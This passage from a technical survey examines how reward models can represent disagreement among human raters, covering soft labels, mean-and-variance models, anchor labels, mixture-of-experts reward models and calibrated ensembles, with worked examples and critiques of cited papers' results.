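Most preference datasets have only one vote per comparison, so several earlier methods estimated how a panel would have voted. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to judge each pair ten times, then trained a reward model to score the two answers further apart when those ten judgments agreed. They tested it on 150 pairs for which three people had estimated how ten others would vote. The correlation with those estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on questions with several acceptable answers and stayed at 0.80 on questions with a single correct answer. Repeated samples from one language model may vary for different reasons than people's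 votes do, so these results are weak evidence that the method captures human disagreement.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on the same human labels and averaged the differences between their scores for the chosen and rejected responses. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average was negative, meaning that it favored the response the rater had rejected. They replaced each label with a soft label computed from this average, which in effect reverses those choices. GPT-4 agreed with the raters on only 16% of the pairs with the most negative averages, so many of those labels were probably mistakes. But a reward model trained on pooled labels predicts the majority's preference, so this method would also treat a minority's sincere choice as a mistake and reverse it, suppressing the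 minority's preference as rater weights can.

### What soft labels change in practice

Zhu and colleagues compared soft and hard labels for *TASTE*. They used a fixed vision-language model to turn each prompt and image into numbers, and trained small networks to convert these into scores. The predicted vote is σ(τ × (s(A) − s(B))), where s is an image's score and τ is a learned scaling factor. They fitted this prediction to the share of designers who chose A, giving more weight to pairs on which the designers agreed. They then varied the network size, two settings that limit overfitting, and whether the labels were hard or soft. Accuracy stayed at about 0.583 ± 0.011 throughout, so label type made no clear difference.

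Accuracy is a poor test of soft labels, though, because it depends only on which output scores higher, and majority labels exaggerate vote shares without changing the expected winner. A larger problem is that the best model in this comparison was right on only 68% of unanimous pairs, for which hard and soft labels are identical. The sweep also didn't compare weighted with unweighted training, so *TASTE* offers no evidence that agreement weighting helps.

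In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models of several sizes on soft labels and on majority labels from the same votes. The table shows results on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, with model sizes in billions of parameters. HelpSteer3 is a later dataset in the HelpSteer series.

| Training data and model size | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, majority | Log loss, soft | Log loss, majority |
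|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 55.6% | 56.2% | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 60.4% | 59.9% | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 57.3% | 57.4% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 60.4% | 60.0% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 59.0% | 59.0% | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Accuracy differs by less than a percentage point in every row. Log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, is much lower with soft labels in three rows, equal in one and higher in one. Several of these models have a log loss above 0.69, which is what predicting 50:50 every time would give. Fang and colleagues discarded tied votes, so the soft-label models weren't trained on pure soft labels.

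The difference was clearer in policy training. Fang and colleagues trained policies with reward models built from MultiPref and scored the outputs with a larger reward model. With majority labels, quality soon fell as the policy learned to produce outputs that its reward model scored too highly. Soft labels did not lead to the same rapid decline. This is the best reason in these experiments to prefer soft labels, although people did not judge the outputs.

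Research on classification supports the same conclusion. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) traces training on soft labels to a 2019 study with about 51 raters per image, in which soft labels made image classifiers more robust and their probabilities more accurate. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that soft labels did not significantly improve accuracy on hate-speech posts that divided raters (0.605 against 0.595 at the boundary between hateful and offensive). The soft-label model was less confident when it was wrong, but about 70% of its predictions on disputed posts still matched the majority.

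Developers may be able to get much of this benefit without retraining. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) used comments that five raters had each graded for cyberbullying severity. It measured error with the Brier score, the squared difference between predicted and actual vote shares. A model trained on majority labels scored 0.294. Rescaling its probabilities afterward cut this to 0.182, and a more flexible adjustment cut it to 0.164. Neither adjustment used the individual votes. Training on the full votes reduced the error only a little more.

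The table of weights above helps explain why rescaling works for comparisons. Majority labels from panels of five turn true shares of 60%, 70% and 90% into learned probabilities of 68%, 84% and 99%. The score differences behind those probabilities are all about twice what they should be, so dividing every score by 1.93 brings the predictions back to 60%, 70% and 92%. To find the divisor, developers need some comparisons with several votes each, and they should fit it to all of those votes rather than to the winning labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) warns that the winning label overstates the majority's share when raters truly disagree. Rescaling fails with very large panels because their majorities almost always favor the more popular response, so 60:40 and 90:10 pairs get nearly identical labels.

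### Why a small score gap is ambiguous

Developers would also benefit if an aggregate model could identify divisive answers, because they could send those comparisons to more raters or keep them out of policy training. The obvious signal is the gap between the two answers' scores, since a small gap predicts a close vote.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3-8B models on either majority labels or every vote. On MultiPref, the majority model predicted 66.3% of individual votes correctly and the all-vote model 64.8%. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 68.3% and 67.8%. With 500 test pairs per dataset, neither difference is large enough to show that one kind of label is better.

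They used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the score gap identifies divisive pairs, those in which each answer had raters who significantly preferred it. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random divisive pair as more likely to be divisive than a random pair from the rest. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Here, a smaller score gap counted as a stronger sign that a pair was divisive. On MultiPref, AUROC was 0.458 for the majority model and 0.438 for the all-vote model. On HelpSteer2, it was 0.482 and 0.489, respectively. Small gaps therefore identified divisive pairs slightly worse than chance.

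Part of the failure is practical. A model that predicted vote shares well would give divisive pairs smaller gaps than pairs with a clear winner, and would score above 0.5. Training on every vote, which is equivalent to using soft labels, made the MultiPref model less confident overall but didn't teach it which pairs divide people. Its average predicted probability fell from 0.79 to 0.67 for pairs with high agreement, and from 0.66 to 0.58 for pairs that most raters had called a tie.

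Better predictions wouldn't solve the other problem, which is that the score gap can't distinguish two equally good answers from two that split the raters into firmly opposed halves. Both pairs produce a 50:50 vote, so the correct gap is zero for both. A policy could safely give either of the equally good answers, but either answer from the divisive pair would disappoint half its users.

### Adding a variance to each score

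A mean-and-variance model replaces each output's single score with a range. It assumes that raters' rewards for an output follow a normal distribution, and predicts the average μ and the standard deviation s. If the rewards for two outputs vary independently, then:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which has almost the same shape as the logistic function. Suppose a safe answer and a divisive answer both have an average reward of 2, but their standard deviations are 0.5 and 3. They split the vote 50:50 against each other. Against a weak answer with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the safe answer wins 99.8% of votes and the divisive one wins 74%. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can fit all three results.

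Zhang and colleagues trained such a model on graded labels, where a reward difference of less than 0.5 corresponds to a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 to a slight preference, and anything larger to a significant one. To find divisive pairs, they looked for those with similar average rewards and large standard deviations. AUROC for finding these pairs rose to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, with the same accuracy as the ordinary models. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the whole distribution of 1-to-5 scores reached an AUROC of 0.648.

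Much of the improvement may come from the graded labels. Zhang and colleagues also trained an earlier mean-and-variance model, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, which uses only the winner of each comparison. Its AUROC on MultiPref was 0.549, and its accuracy fell to 53%. The newer model also allows for correlation between the two answers' rewards, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each change contributed.

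An AUROC of 0.615 is also too low for automatic filtering. About 11% of MultiPref pairs are divisive in this sense. If the detector's values followed normal distributions with equal variance, and developers flagged the most suspicious tenth of pairs, only about one flagged pair in five would be divisive. The flags could help developers decide where to collect more votes, but deleting every flagged pair would discard many good comparisons.

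A large variance doesn't show why raters disagree. Scores for a confusing answer that people judge at random can vary as much as scores for an answer that splits raters into two factions. And since the model stores only a mean and a variance, a developer can't use it to find out which users would like the answer.

### Fixing the scale with anchor labels

Fang and colleagues also point out that comparisons that record only a winner can't determine the scale of the variance in a mean-and-variance model. Doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves the fraction inside Φ the same, so every predicted vote stays the same too. Zhang and colleagues' graded labels do fix the scale, because their boundaries at 0.5 and 1.5 don't move when the rewards double.

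This ambiguity doesn't affect how outputs rank. If every average and standard deviation doubles, the order stays the same, even under a cautious rule such as the average minus one standard deviation. The practical problem is that when few comparisons overlap, a model can fit almost any vote with either a smaller difference in averages or a larger spread. When Fang and colleagues trained a mean-and-variance model on winners alone, its predicted averages and standard deviations were strongly correlated, so the spread added little separate information.

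Their remedy is to collect anchor labels, which judge one response at a time against two fixed standards. In effect, each response gets a grade of bad, normal or good. Call the thresholds t₁ and t₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the normal curve that correspond to the shares of raters who place the response above each. Then:

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = t₁ + s × z₁

If the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 84% of raters put a response above the lower one and 50% put it above the higher one, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. If 98% put another response above the lower threshold and 50% put it above the higher one, then z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0, so the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 1. 16% of raters call the first response bad by putting it below the lower threshold, compared with 2% for the second.

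Fang and colleagues added a loss for these labels to the soft-label loss. The table shows the accuracy of their 8-billion-parameter models. It gives a range for anchors because they tried three sources of anchor labels.

| Training data | Test | Soft labels, one score | Mean and variance | With anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 60.4% | 60.9% | 60.5–61.3% |
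| HelpSteer2 | RewardBench | 87.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | PPE-P | 60.4% | 60.4% | 61.3–61.8% |

The gain is large on RewardBench after training on MultiPref, and small elsewhere. Policies trained on the anchored models also improved more steadily than the others. When Fang and colleagues used the models to choose the best of several responses, ranking by a low point in each response's range worked better than ranking by the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that a cautious rule helped.

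It is less clear that the gains come from a better estimate of human disagreement, because the anchor labels came from an existing reward model and two AI judges, not from the raters. That reward model scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so the new models may have improved simply by learning from a stronger one. Fang and colleagues could have checked this by training an ordinary one-score model on the same extra labels.

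An AI judge that gives each response a single grade also can't show how much people differ about it. The anchor loss then trains the model to estimate how hard the judge's grade is to predict, rather than how much people disagree. Developers who want the variance to measure disagreement should ask several people to grade each response. They may not need to do this for the whole dataset, since Fang and colleagues kept most of the benefit with half of the anchor labels.

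### What the design assumes, and how it fails

Training one model on soft labels means assuming that the raters represent the users, that a single score per output describes the raters' votes well enough, and that the pooled vote is a fair basis for one policy. Adding a variance to each score relaxes the second assumption, but still treats raters as interchangeable.

The usual check is whether about 70% of new votes agree with the model on the pairs for which it predicts a 70% vote. This can detect exaggerated predictions, such as those caused by weighting or majority labels, but not factions. Suppose 70% of raters belong to one faction and 30% to another with opposite tastes, and everyone follows their faction's taste 90% of the time. The pooled vote is then 66:34, and a perfect aggregate model passes the check by predicting that split.

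The failure shows when developers calculate the log loss separately for each rater, which requires rater codes.

| Rater | Log loss of the 66:34 prediction |
|---|---|
| Larger faction | 0.48 |
| Smaller faction | 1.01 |
| Rater who chooses at random | 0.75 |
| Average of the two factions | 0.64 |

The average log loss is below the 0.69 of a coin toss, so the model appears to work. For the smaller faction, the loss is far above 0.69, and higher than it would be for a rater who chose at random. If the loss for some raters stays far above 0.69 on new comparisons, carelessness can't explain it, and the aggregate model is predicting the opposite of what those raters want.

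## Train a mixture of experts

An aggregate model fails the smaller faction in the last example because it makes the same prediction for everyone. A mixture of experts could give each faction its own scoring function. Whether it does depends on how developers combine the experts' outputs and what information they give the gate.

### Averaging scores or averaging probabilities

Suppose one expert scores answer A 4 points above answer B, another scores it 4 points below, and the gate gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If developers average the scores, the gap is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.6, and the predicted share of votes for A is σ(1.6) = 0.83. If they convert each expert's gap to a probability and then average the probabilities, the prediction is 0.7 × 0.982 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.69. The second prediction is about right when 70% of raters firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B.

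A mixture that averages its experts' scores is still a single scoring function, so it has the same limits as an aggregate model, however many experts it contains. Shrinking all the scores would correct the prediction for A and B, but it can't correct the predictions for a whole set of outputs. The table adds an answer C, which the first expert scores 4 points below B and the second 4 points above B.

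| Method | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probabilities | 69% | 69% | 70% |
| Averaged scores | 83% | 83% | 96% |
| Averaged scores, shrunk to fit the first two pairs | 69% | 69% | 84% |

Two factions with opposite rankings would split about 70:30 on all three pairs, and only averaged probabilities can reproduce that.

Policy training still needs one number per output, so developers who fit a mixture by averaging the experts' probabilities often average their scores afterward, as *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) does. In the example, the policy would then train on a score gap of 1.6, although a 69% vote corresponds to a gap of 0.81. With β = 5, the odds of A over B would grow by a factor of about 3,000 instead of 58. That is the intended result if the developers want the average reward and trust the experts' scores to measure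 strength of preference. Developers who want the policy to reflect the size of the vote should convert the averaged probability back into a score gap.

### Gates that read the prompt and gates that know the rater

A gate that reads only the prompt gives the experts the same weights for every rater. It can favor one expert for recipes and another for legal questions, which helps if people want different things from different kinds of question. But if raters disagree about answers to the same recipe question, the gate can only estimate how many are on each side. It can't predict which raters will choose the long answer.

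The gate needs information about the rater, such as a rater code, a recruitment pool or earlier choices, to distinguish factions that disagree on the same prompt. Suppose 70% of raters prefer long answers, 30% prefer short ones, and everyone follows their own faction's taste 90% of the time. The gate should start by giving a new rater a 30% chance of belonging to the short-answer faction. If the rater picks a short answer, the chance rises to 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79%. After a second short answer, it is 97%. The mixture then predicts an 88% chance that the rater's next pick will be short, while a mixture whose gate uses only the prompt would still predict 34%.

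Weaker tastes take much longer to identify. If raters follow their faction's taste only 60% of the time, the gate needs about 47 choices from a typical member of the smaller faction to identify their faction with 95% confidence. A project that collects 200 labels from each rater has enough data to do this for its raters, but few users would answer 47 questions before getting a personalized response.

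*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies an alternative with no fixed set of experts. A single model receives a few comparisons from a new person as part of its input and infers that person's reward function from them. This might suit a population whose tastes vary continuously.

### Fitting the experts

The usual loss for a mixture that averages probabilities is:

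loss = −ln Σ w_k × σ(s_k(chosen) − s_k(rejected))

The sum runs over the experts, where s_k is the score from expert k and w_k is that expert's weight. Training requires choosing which expert should learn from each label. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) uses expectation-maximization, a standard method that alternates between assigning the labels and updating the model.

In the running example, one expert gives the long answer a 90% chance, the other gives it 15%, and their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Each expert's share of a label is proportional to its weight times the probability it gave the rater's choice. When a rater votes for the long answer, these products are 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, so the first expert gets 90% of the label and the second gets 10%. When a rater votes for the short answer, the products are 0.06 and 0.34, so the first expert gets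 15% and the second gets 85%.

Each expert then trains on every label, in proportion to its share of that label. If the mixture weights are the same for every prompt, each expert's new weight is its average share. If a gate computes the weights, it trains to predict the shares from the prompt or the rater. These steps repeat until the shares stop changing. Developers don't need a special algorithm, because ordinary gradient descent on the loss above divides each label in the same proportions.

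Training on the running example's 3:2 vote leaves both experts and their weights unchanged. The first expert receives 2.7 votes for the long answer and 0.3 for the short one, which matches the 90% it already predicted. The second receives 0.3 and 1.7, which matches its 15%, and the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4. But two identical experts that each predicted 60% would also stay as they were. Anonymous votes on one comparison fit both solutions equally well, so the starting point determines the result.

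Rater codes change this because they let developers assign whole raters to experts instead of separate labels. Developers multiply the probabilities that an expert gave to each of a rater's choices, the calculation behind the 79% and 97% above. In the clustering step before their max-min policy training, Chakraborty and colleagues assign each rater entirely to the cluster whose reward model best fits that rater's labels, refit each cluster's model on its raters' labels, and repeat.

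Assigning each rater entirely to one cluster works well if each has many labels, but with few labels it can split raters into groups that don't really differ. Suppose every rater has a 70% chance of picking the long answer, and each judges five similar comparisons. By chance, 53% of raters will pick it four or five times. If these raters form one cluster and the rest form another, the refitted models predict that raters pick the long answer 86% of the time in the first cluster and 52% in the second. Each rater already fits their current cluster best, so no one is reassigned and the procedure stops there. With shared assignments and enough raters, the best fit would give both experts 70%.

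Experts that start with identical scores and weights receive identical updates and never separate, so developers start them from different random values. Because different starting values can lead to different solutions, developers should fit the mixture several times and keep the version that best predicts held-out choices. They should also check whether the same experts appear each time, perhaps in a different order. If the experts themselves differ, the data probably don't support a stable division.

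### Penalties, collapse and the number of experts

A common failure is collapse, in which one expert gets nearly all the weight. An expert that is slightly better early in training receives more of the labels, improves faster and so receives even more. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, trained mixtures for robot control and found that, without a penalty for unequal use, one expert dominated within the first 1,000 of 10,000 training epochs.

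Their penalty applies to each expert's average weight over a batch of data, so one expert can dominate on half of the inputs and another on the other half. The penalty in *MiCRo* instead pushes the weights toward equality on every prompt, which discourages the gate from favoring any expert. With two experts and *MiCRo*'s setting of 0.5, moving from 50:50 weights to 90:10 adds 0.18 to the loss. In the earlier example of raters who choose their favorite 80% of the time, knowing each rater's group lowered the log loss by only 0.11. Confident weights would often add more to the penalty than they take off the log loss.

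Wang and colleagues measured this effect on answers from Reddit forums, using the same architecture as *MiCRo* with five experts. The gates gave the experts nearly equal weights on each prompt. On a scale where 1 means exactly equal weights, *MiCRo* scored 1.000 and a plain mixture with no penalties scored 0.996.

They then added three penalties. The first favors unequal weights on each prompt, the second favors equal use of the experts across a batch, and the third discourages experts from producing correlated score gaps. In a test of 27 combinations of settings, each run once, using the first penalty without the second always led to collapse. Using the first two without the third made the gate decisive but left the experts near-duplicates, with score gaps correlated at about 0.75 to 0.78. Collapsed models were about as accurate as the others, at 70% to 71%, so a developer who monitored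 only accuracy would miss the failure.

Penalties for unequal use of the experts assume that the preference patterns are about equally common. With two experts and the default settings in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, the penalty would be 0.27 higher for average weights of 90:10 than for 50:50. If one faction contains 10% of raters, the penalty could lead the model to assign many of the majority's labels to that faction's expert. Developers who expect a small faction should use a weaker penalty or replace the equal target with their estimate of the faction's size.

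In *MiCRo*'s tests, accuracy suffered with too few experts and stayed stable with more, but larger mixtures needed more labeled examples to train the gate for particular users. *MiCRo* suggests merging experts whose predictions are highly correlated on held-out data. Wang and colleagues found that between 10 and 50 experts, each ten added made individual experts less specialized. Both results support the earlier rule of choosing the smallest number of experts that predicts well.

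### What MiCRo learned

*MiCRo* trains in two stages. The first fits several linear heads on top of a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters, using the mixture loss, a prompt gate and the penalty described above. The second adds context to the prompt, such as a request for an expansive, detailed response, and retrains only the gate.

The second stage uses the Hedge algorithm. For each labeled comparison, Hedge multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−loss/τ), where loss is the expert's log loss on that comparison, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The gate learns to predict these weights from the prompt and context. At the paper's setting of τ = 0.001, an advantage of 0.01 in log loss multiplies an expert's relative weight by about 22,000, so the gate learns to pick the best expert for each context rather than blend them. The gate needs 50 examples for each kind of context.

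The table shows average accuracy across the criteria in each test. RPR (Reasonable Preference Reversal) contains comparisons in which the better response depends on the criterion, such as clarity or creativity. The static mixture uses the same weights for every prompt.

| Training data | Test data | Single head | Static mixture | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
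| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| preference-700K | RPR | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

The gain of 16 points over a single head in the second row is by far the largest, but we can learn little from it about disagreement between raters. *MiCRo* built its training data from HelpSteer2 and RPR by taking responses rated on several criteria and making a separate comparison for each criterion. A response rated higher than the other for verbosity but lower for correctness appears once as the winner and once as the loser. *MiCRo* also removed training pairs in which every criterion favored the same response. The conflicts therefore come from differences between criteria, and would exist even if every rater gave the same ratings.

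A single head that isn't given the context can't match both labels. But one trained on preference-700K, a large collection of ordinary comparisons, scored 80.0% on the same test, and *MiCRo* beat it by only one point. With about 700 test pairs, that difference could easily be chance. *MiCRo* also trained its gate on examples that named the criterion, while the single head wasn't trained on any. It would be fairer to compare *MiCRo* with a single model trained on the same examples with the same context.

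The static mixture's result in the second row may be wrong, possibly because of a copying error. Its accuracies on all nine RPR criteria match those in the third row to four decimal places, although the training data differ. In a repeat with an 8-billion-parameter model, a static mixture trained on RPR scored 60.6%, slightly below the single head's 62.2%, and *MiCRo* scored 84.4%.

The individual heads show that the first stage can separate conflicting criteria. On RPR, one head chose the clearer response 9% of the time and the more creative one 86% of the time. Another chose the clearer response every time and the more creative one 33% of the time. But on HelpSteer2, three of the five heads did best on helpfulness and correctness and the other two did best on verbosity and complexity, so two experts might have been enough. *MiCRo* also reports averages of 92.1% on RPR and 81.1% on HelpSteer2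 for the best head on each criterion. These figures are optimistic because the researchers used the test results to pick the heads.

### What MiCRo's error bound proves

*MiCRo* supports its design with a theorem that a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that no amount of capacity can remove when raters come from different groups. The theorem puts the model's expected loss at or above:

2ρK × variance + H

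K is the number of groups, and ρ is the smallest share any group can have. The variance measures how much the groups differ in their probability of choosing the first response, and H is the uncertainty about a choice that remains once we know the rater's group.

Suppose 70% of raters always choose A and 30% always choose B. The two groups' probabilities of choosing A are 1 and 0, with a variance of 0.25, so the first term is 2 × 0.3 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.30. H is zero because the group determines the choice. The best single model predicts a 70% chance of A and has a loss of 0.61, as in the earlier 70:30 example, which is consistent with the bound.

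But a mixture with no information about the rater also predicts 70% and has a loss of 0.61. Only a model given each rater's group could reach zero. The theorem therefore measures the benefit of knowing the group, not of having several experts. It applies equally to a *MiCRo* model whose gate takes only the prompt as input.

The theorem also has a technical flaw. It averages each group's probability over pairs of responses before calculating the variance. The paper assumes that both responses come independently from the same language model, so each pair is equally likely in either order. Every group's average is therefore exactly 50%, and the variance is zero. Calculating the variance for each pair separately, as in the example above, fixes this.

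A mixture with a prompt gate can still beat a single model when no one set of scores fits the votes on several pairs. If 70% of raters rank A over B over C and the other 30% rank them in reverse, every pair splits 70:30. The best single model instead predicts 64% for A over B, 64% for B over C and 76% for A over C. Its average loss is 0.619, compared with 0.611 for the mixture. This gain of less than 0.01 is much smaller than the 0.11 gained by knowing the rater's group in the earlier example. The mixture helps more when three equal factions hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, cutting the loss from 0.693 to 0.637, but such populations are probably rare. If developers can add either more experts or rater codes, but not both, the codes are usually the better choice.

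### Matching the votes without finding real groups

Developers with anonymous labels can pursue the more modest goal of reproducing the vote shares without recovering the groups behind them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues do this in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* by training an ensemble of reward functions. Each function's whole weight counts toward the output it scores higher, so if 70% of raters prefer A, functions with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. The developers then train a separate policy on each function to offer users a range of views.

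An ensemble is pairwise calibrated to within ε if the average squared difference between its vote shares and the raters' is at most ε. Its reward functions may not match any actual person's taste, even if the ensemble is well calibrated. Suppose raters split 50:50 between long and short answers, and 50:50 between formal and casual ones. An ensemble could match these votes with one function that favors long, formal answers and another that favors short, casual ones. It could also match them by pairing long with casual and short with formal, even if no rater has those combinations of preferences.

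Halpern and colleagues prove four results about such ensembles:

- Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard (NP-hard), even for a single prompt with known vote shares.
- A small ensemble can be approximately calibrated. If developers could copy the preferences of k random raters, the expected squared error on a 70:30 pair would be 0.7 × 0.3 / k. No pair has an expected error above 1/(4k), so 25 functions are enough for an average error of 0.01, which is a typical miss of 10 percentage points.
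- Removing functions that disagree with raters unusually often does limited damage to calibration.
- With enough comparisons, calibration on the training data carries over to new data, apart from a constant error caused by small panels.

The third result offers little protection on contested data. An outlier here is a function whose rate of disagreement with raters is more than β times that of the best possible function, plus a margin. In the MultiPref data, the majority's choice conflicts with 37% of votes, so with β = 3 the threshold is above 100% and no function can exceed it. With a smaller β, outliers can hold more than half of the total weight under the theorem. Developers would still need to inspect the functions.

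The fourth result affects how to interpret the measured error. With four raters per pair, a perfect ensemble would still have an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 / 4 ≈ 0.05 on 70:30 pairs, because the panels' votes vary by chance.

Since finding a perfect ensemble is hard, Halpern and colleagues add one function at a time. They train the first on soft labels, calculate the remaining error on each comparison, train the next function to reduce that error, and readjust every function's weight in the ensemble. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B. If the first function scores A higher, its vote counts as 100% for A, which is 30 points too high, so the next function learns to favor B on that pair. Each function requires another fine-tuning run.

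One experiment used ensembles of up to eight Llama-3-8B models, trained on four datasets including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Ensembles of two to four functions usually had a lower error on new prompts than any single function that picks one output outright, and the gains tapered off at about six. This is weak evidence for choosing an ensemble over an aggregate model trained on soft labels, because the experiment doesn't show that the ensemble predicts raters' votes better than the aggregate model would. If raters split 70:30 in favor of A, a single function that picks A outright has a squared error of 0.09, while the aggregate model can predict 70% and have no error.

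The advantage would have to come from the policies. An ensemble could offer consistent alternatives, such as a policy that is always brief, whereas an aggregate policy with a low β can give varied answers but draws each one separately. Halpern and colleagues tested whether their functions differ by having them rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. Kendall's tau between pairs of functions ranged from −0.33 to 0.69 on MultiPref and from 0.22 to 0.50 on a summarization dataset. The functions rank responses differently, but functions fitted to noise would too. Retraining from different random starts would show whether the same viewpoints return.

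### Experts for topics

In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, the mixture's experts were much more distinct with all three penalties. Wang and colleagues sorted the Reddit forums into four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction) but did not use these categories in training. Purity is the share of an expert's 50 highest-weighted prompts that belong to its main category.

| Measure | Plain mixture | MiCRo | With three penalties |
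|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of weights on each prompt | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.157 |
| Correlation between experts' score gaps | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Purity | 61% | 50% | 85% |
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 72.6% | 70.2% |

These experts specialize in topics. When Wang and colleagues trained 20 experts on preference-700K, a language model described them with phrases such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem" or "asks for personal advice or recommendations". This is expected of a prompt gate, because prompts differ in topic and the gate has no information about raters. A cooking expert therefore isn't evidence of a faction of raters. The two- or three-point loss in accuracy came mainly from the two broadest categories, where the gate often gave most of the weight to an expert other than the best one.

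The distinct experts were easier to adapt to new preferences. Wang and colleagues froze the experts trained on preference-700K and retrained only the gate on 50 examples for each of seven RPR criteria. The mixture with three penalties gained 26 points in accuracy, reaching 72.1%, while *MiCRo* and the plain mixture gained 9 to 10 points, reaching about 53%. A single head scored 45%. In the *MiCRo* paper, a single head trained on the same collection scored 80%, so the two papers' tests are not comparable.

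The size of the advantage depends heavily on the data. When Wang and colleagues trained the experts on comparisons from LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers, the mixture with three penalties reached 79.2% and the plain mixture 78.7%. On PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users, the plain mixture lost 0.7 points after adaptation, while the mixture with penalties gained 2.5. Distinct experts help the model follow a named criterion, but the evidence that they help with a person's overall preferences is much weaker.

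### Mixtures for policies and robot control

Bohne and colleagues apply the same fitting method to policies instead of reward models. Their experts are versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained with Direct Preference Optimization. In one experiment, automatic scoring functions labeled movie reviews for positive sentiment, informativeness or grammar, and the mixture had to separate these three sources using data that didn't identify which one had produced each label.

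Training barely separated the labels by source. Each expert started with a one-third share of every label, and after training, its average share of the labels from its matching source was 0.31 to 0.35. The mixture beat a single policy on sentiment (0.654 to 0.610) and grammar (0.241 to 0.216) but lost on informativeness (0.326 to 0.363). Fixing all the weights at one third gave nearly the same results, so learning the weights contributed little.

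In a second experiment, the prompts asked for either movie or book reviews, which suits a prompt gate better. The mixture raised the sentiment score from 0.603 to 0.639 for movies and from 0.648 to 0.734 for books. The gate could also use information about users, but Bohne and colleagues did not test this.

To define one reward for the mixture, they take the logarithm of the weighted average of e^score. This reward stays close to the highest expert score, and it depends on the arbitrary constant that can be added to each expert's scores without changing its predicted votes. Suppose the first expert from the start of this section scores A and B at 2 and −2, and the second scores them at −2 and 2. A's combined reward is then 0.81 higher than B's. If we add 10 to both of the second expert's scores, B's is 4.0 higher than A's. Developers who combine separately trained reward models should avoid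 this rule unless they have fixed these constants.

*PrefMoE* reports larger gains, but in robot control rather than language. Raters compared recordings of simulated robots, and a reward model with four experts scored each recording. On walking and running tasks with labels from 100 raters, the resulting policies averaged 84.3, compared with 77.4 for the same model with one expert. Two experts gave 4.2 points of that 6.9-point gain. The gain was negligible with ten raters and grew with the number of raters. On the five object-handling tasks, the average rose only from 73.4% to 74.6%, and the mixture did worse than the single-expert model on two of them.

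Yuan and colleagues attribute the gains to experts that specialize in different raters' criteria. This is unlikely, because *PrefMoE* averages the experts' scores and its gate takes only the recording as input, so the model applies the same scoring function to every rater. When the researchers reversed an extra 30% of the labels at random, *PrefMoE* kept 88% of its performance, while the single-expert model kept 74%. Specialization probably doesn't explain this advantage either, since random reversals don't reflect any rater's criteria and the gate has no information about which labels are wrong. A simpler explanation is that averaging several experts reduces errors, as it often does in ensembles. Testing this would require comparing *PrefMoE* with a single-expert model that has as many parameters, or with an ordinary ensemble of four models.

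### Assumptions and signs of failure

For a mixture of experts to work well, a few shared patterns must explain much of the lasting disagreement among raters. Each pattern must also hold across many prompts and have enough labels to train an expert. To serve individual users, the gate must have the same kind of information about them as it had about raters.

Developers can check for most failures before they train a policy.

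| Sign | Likely meaning | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| One expert has nearly all the average weight | Collapse, or a single shared preference | A stronger penalty for unequal use; if that doesn't help, an aggregate model |
| Weights are nearly equal on every input | The gate hasn't learned to choose | A weaker penalty for unequal weights on each input, or more information for the gate |
| Two experts' score gaps are highly correlated | Duplicate experts | Merging them |
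| Different restarts produce different experts | No stable structure in the labels | Fewer experts, or rater codes |
| An expert predicts about 50:50 on everything | It has collected careless raters | A model of rater reliability |
| Weights follow the topic of the prompt | Experts for topics rather than factions | A gate with information about the rater |

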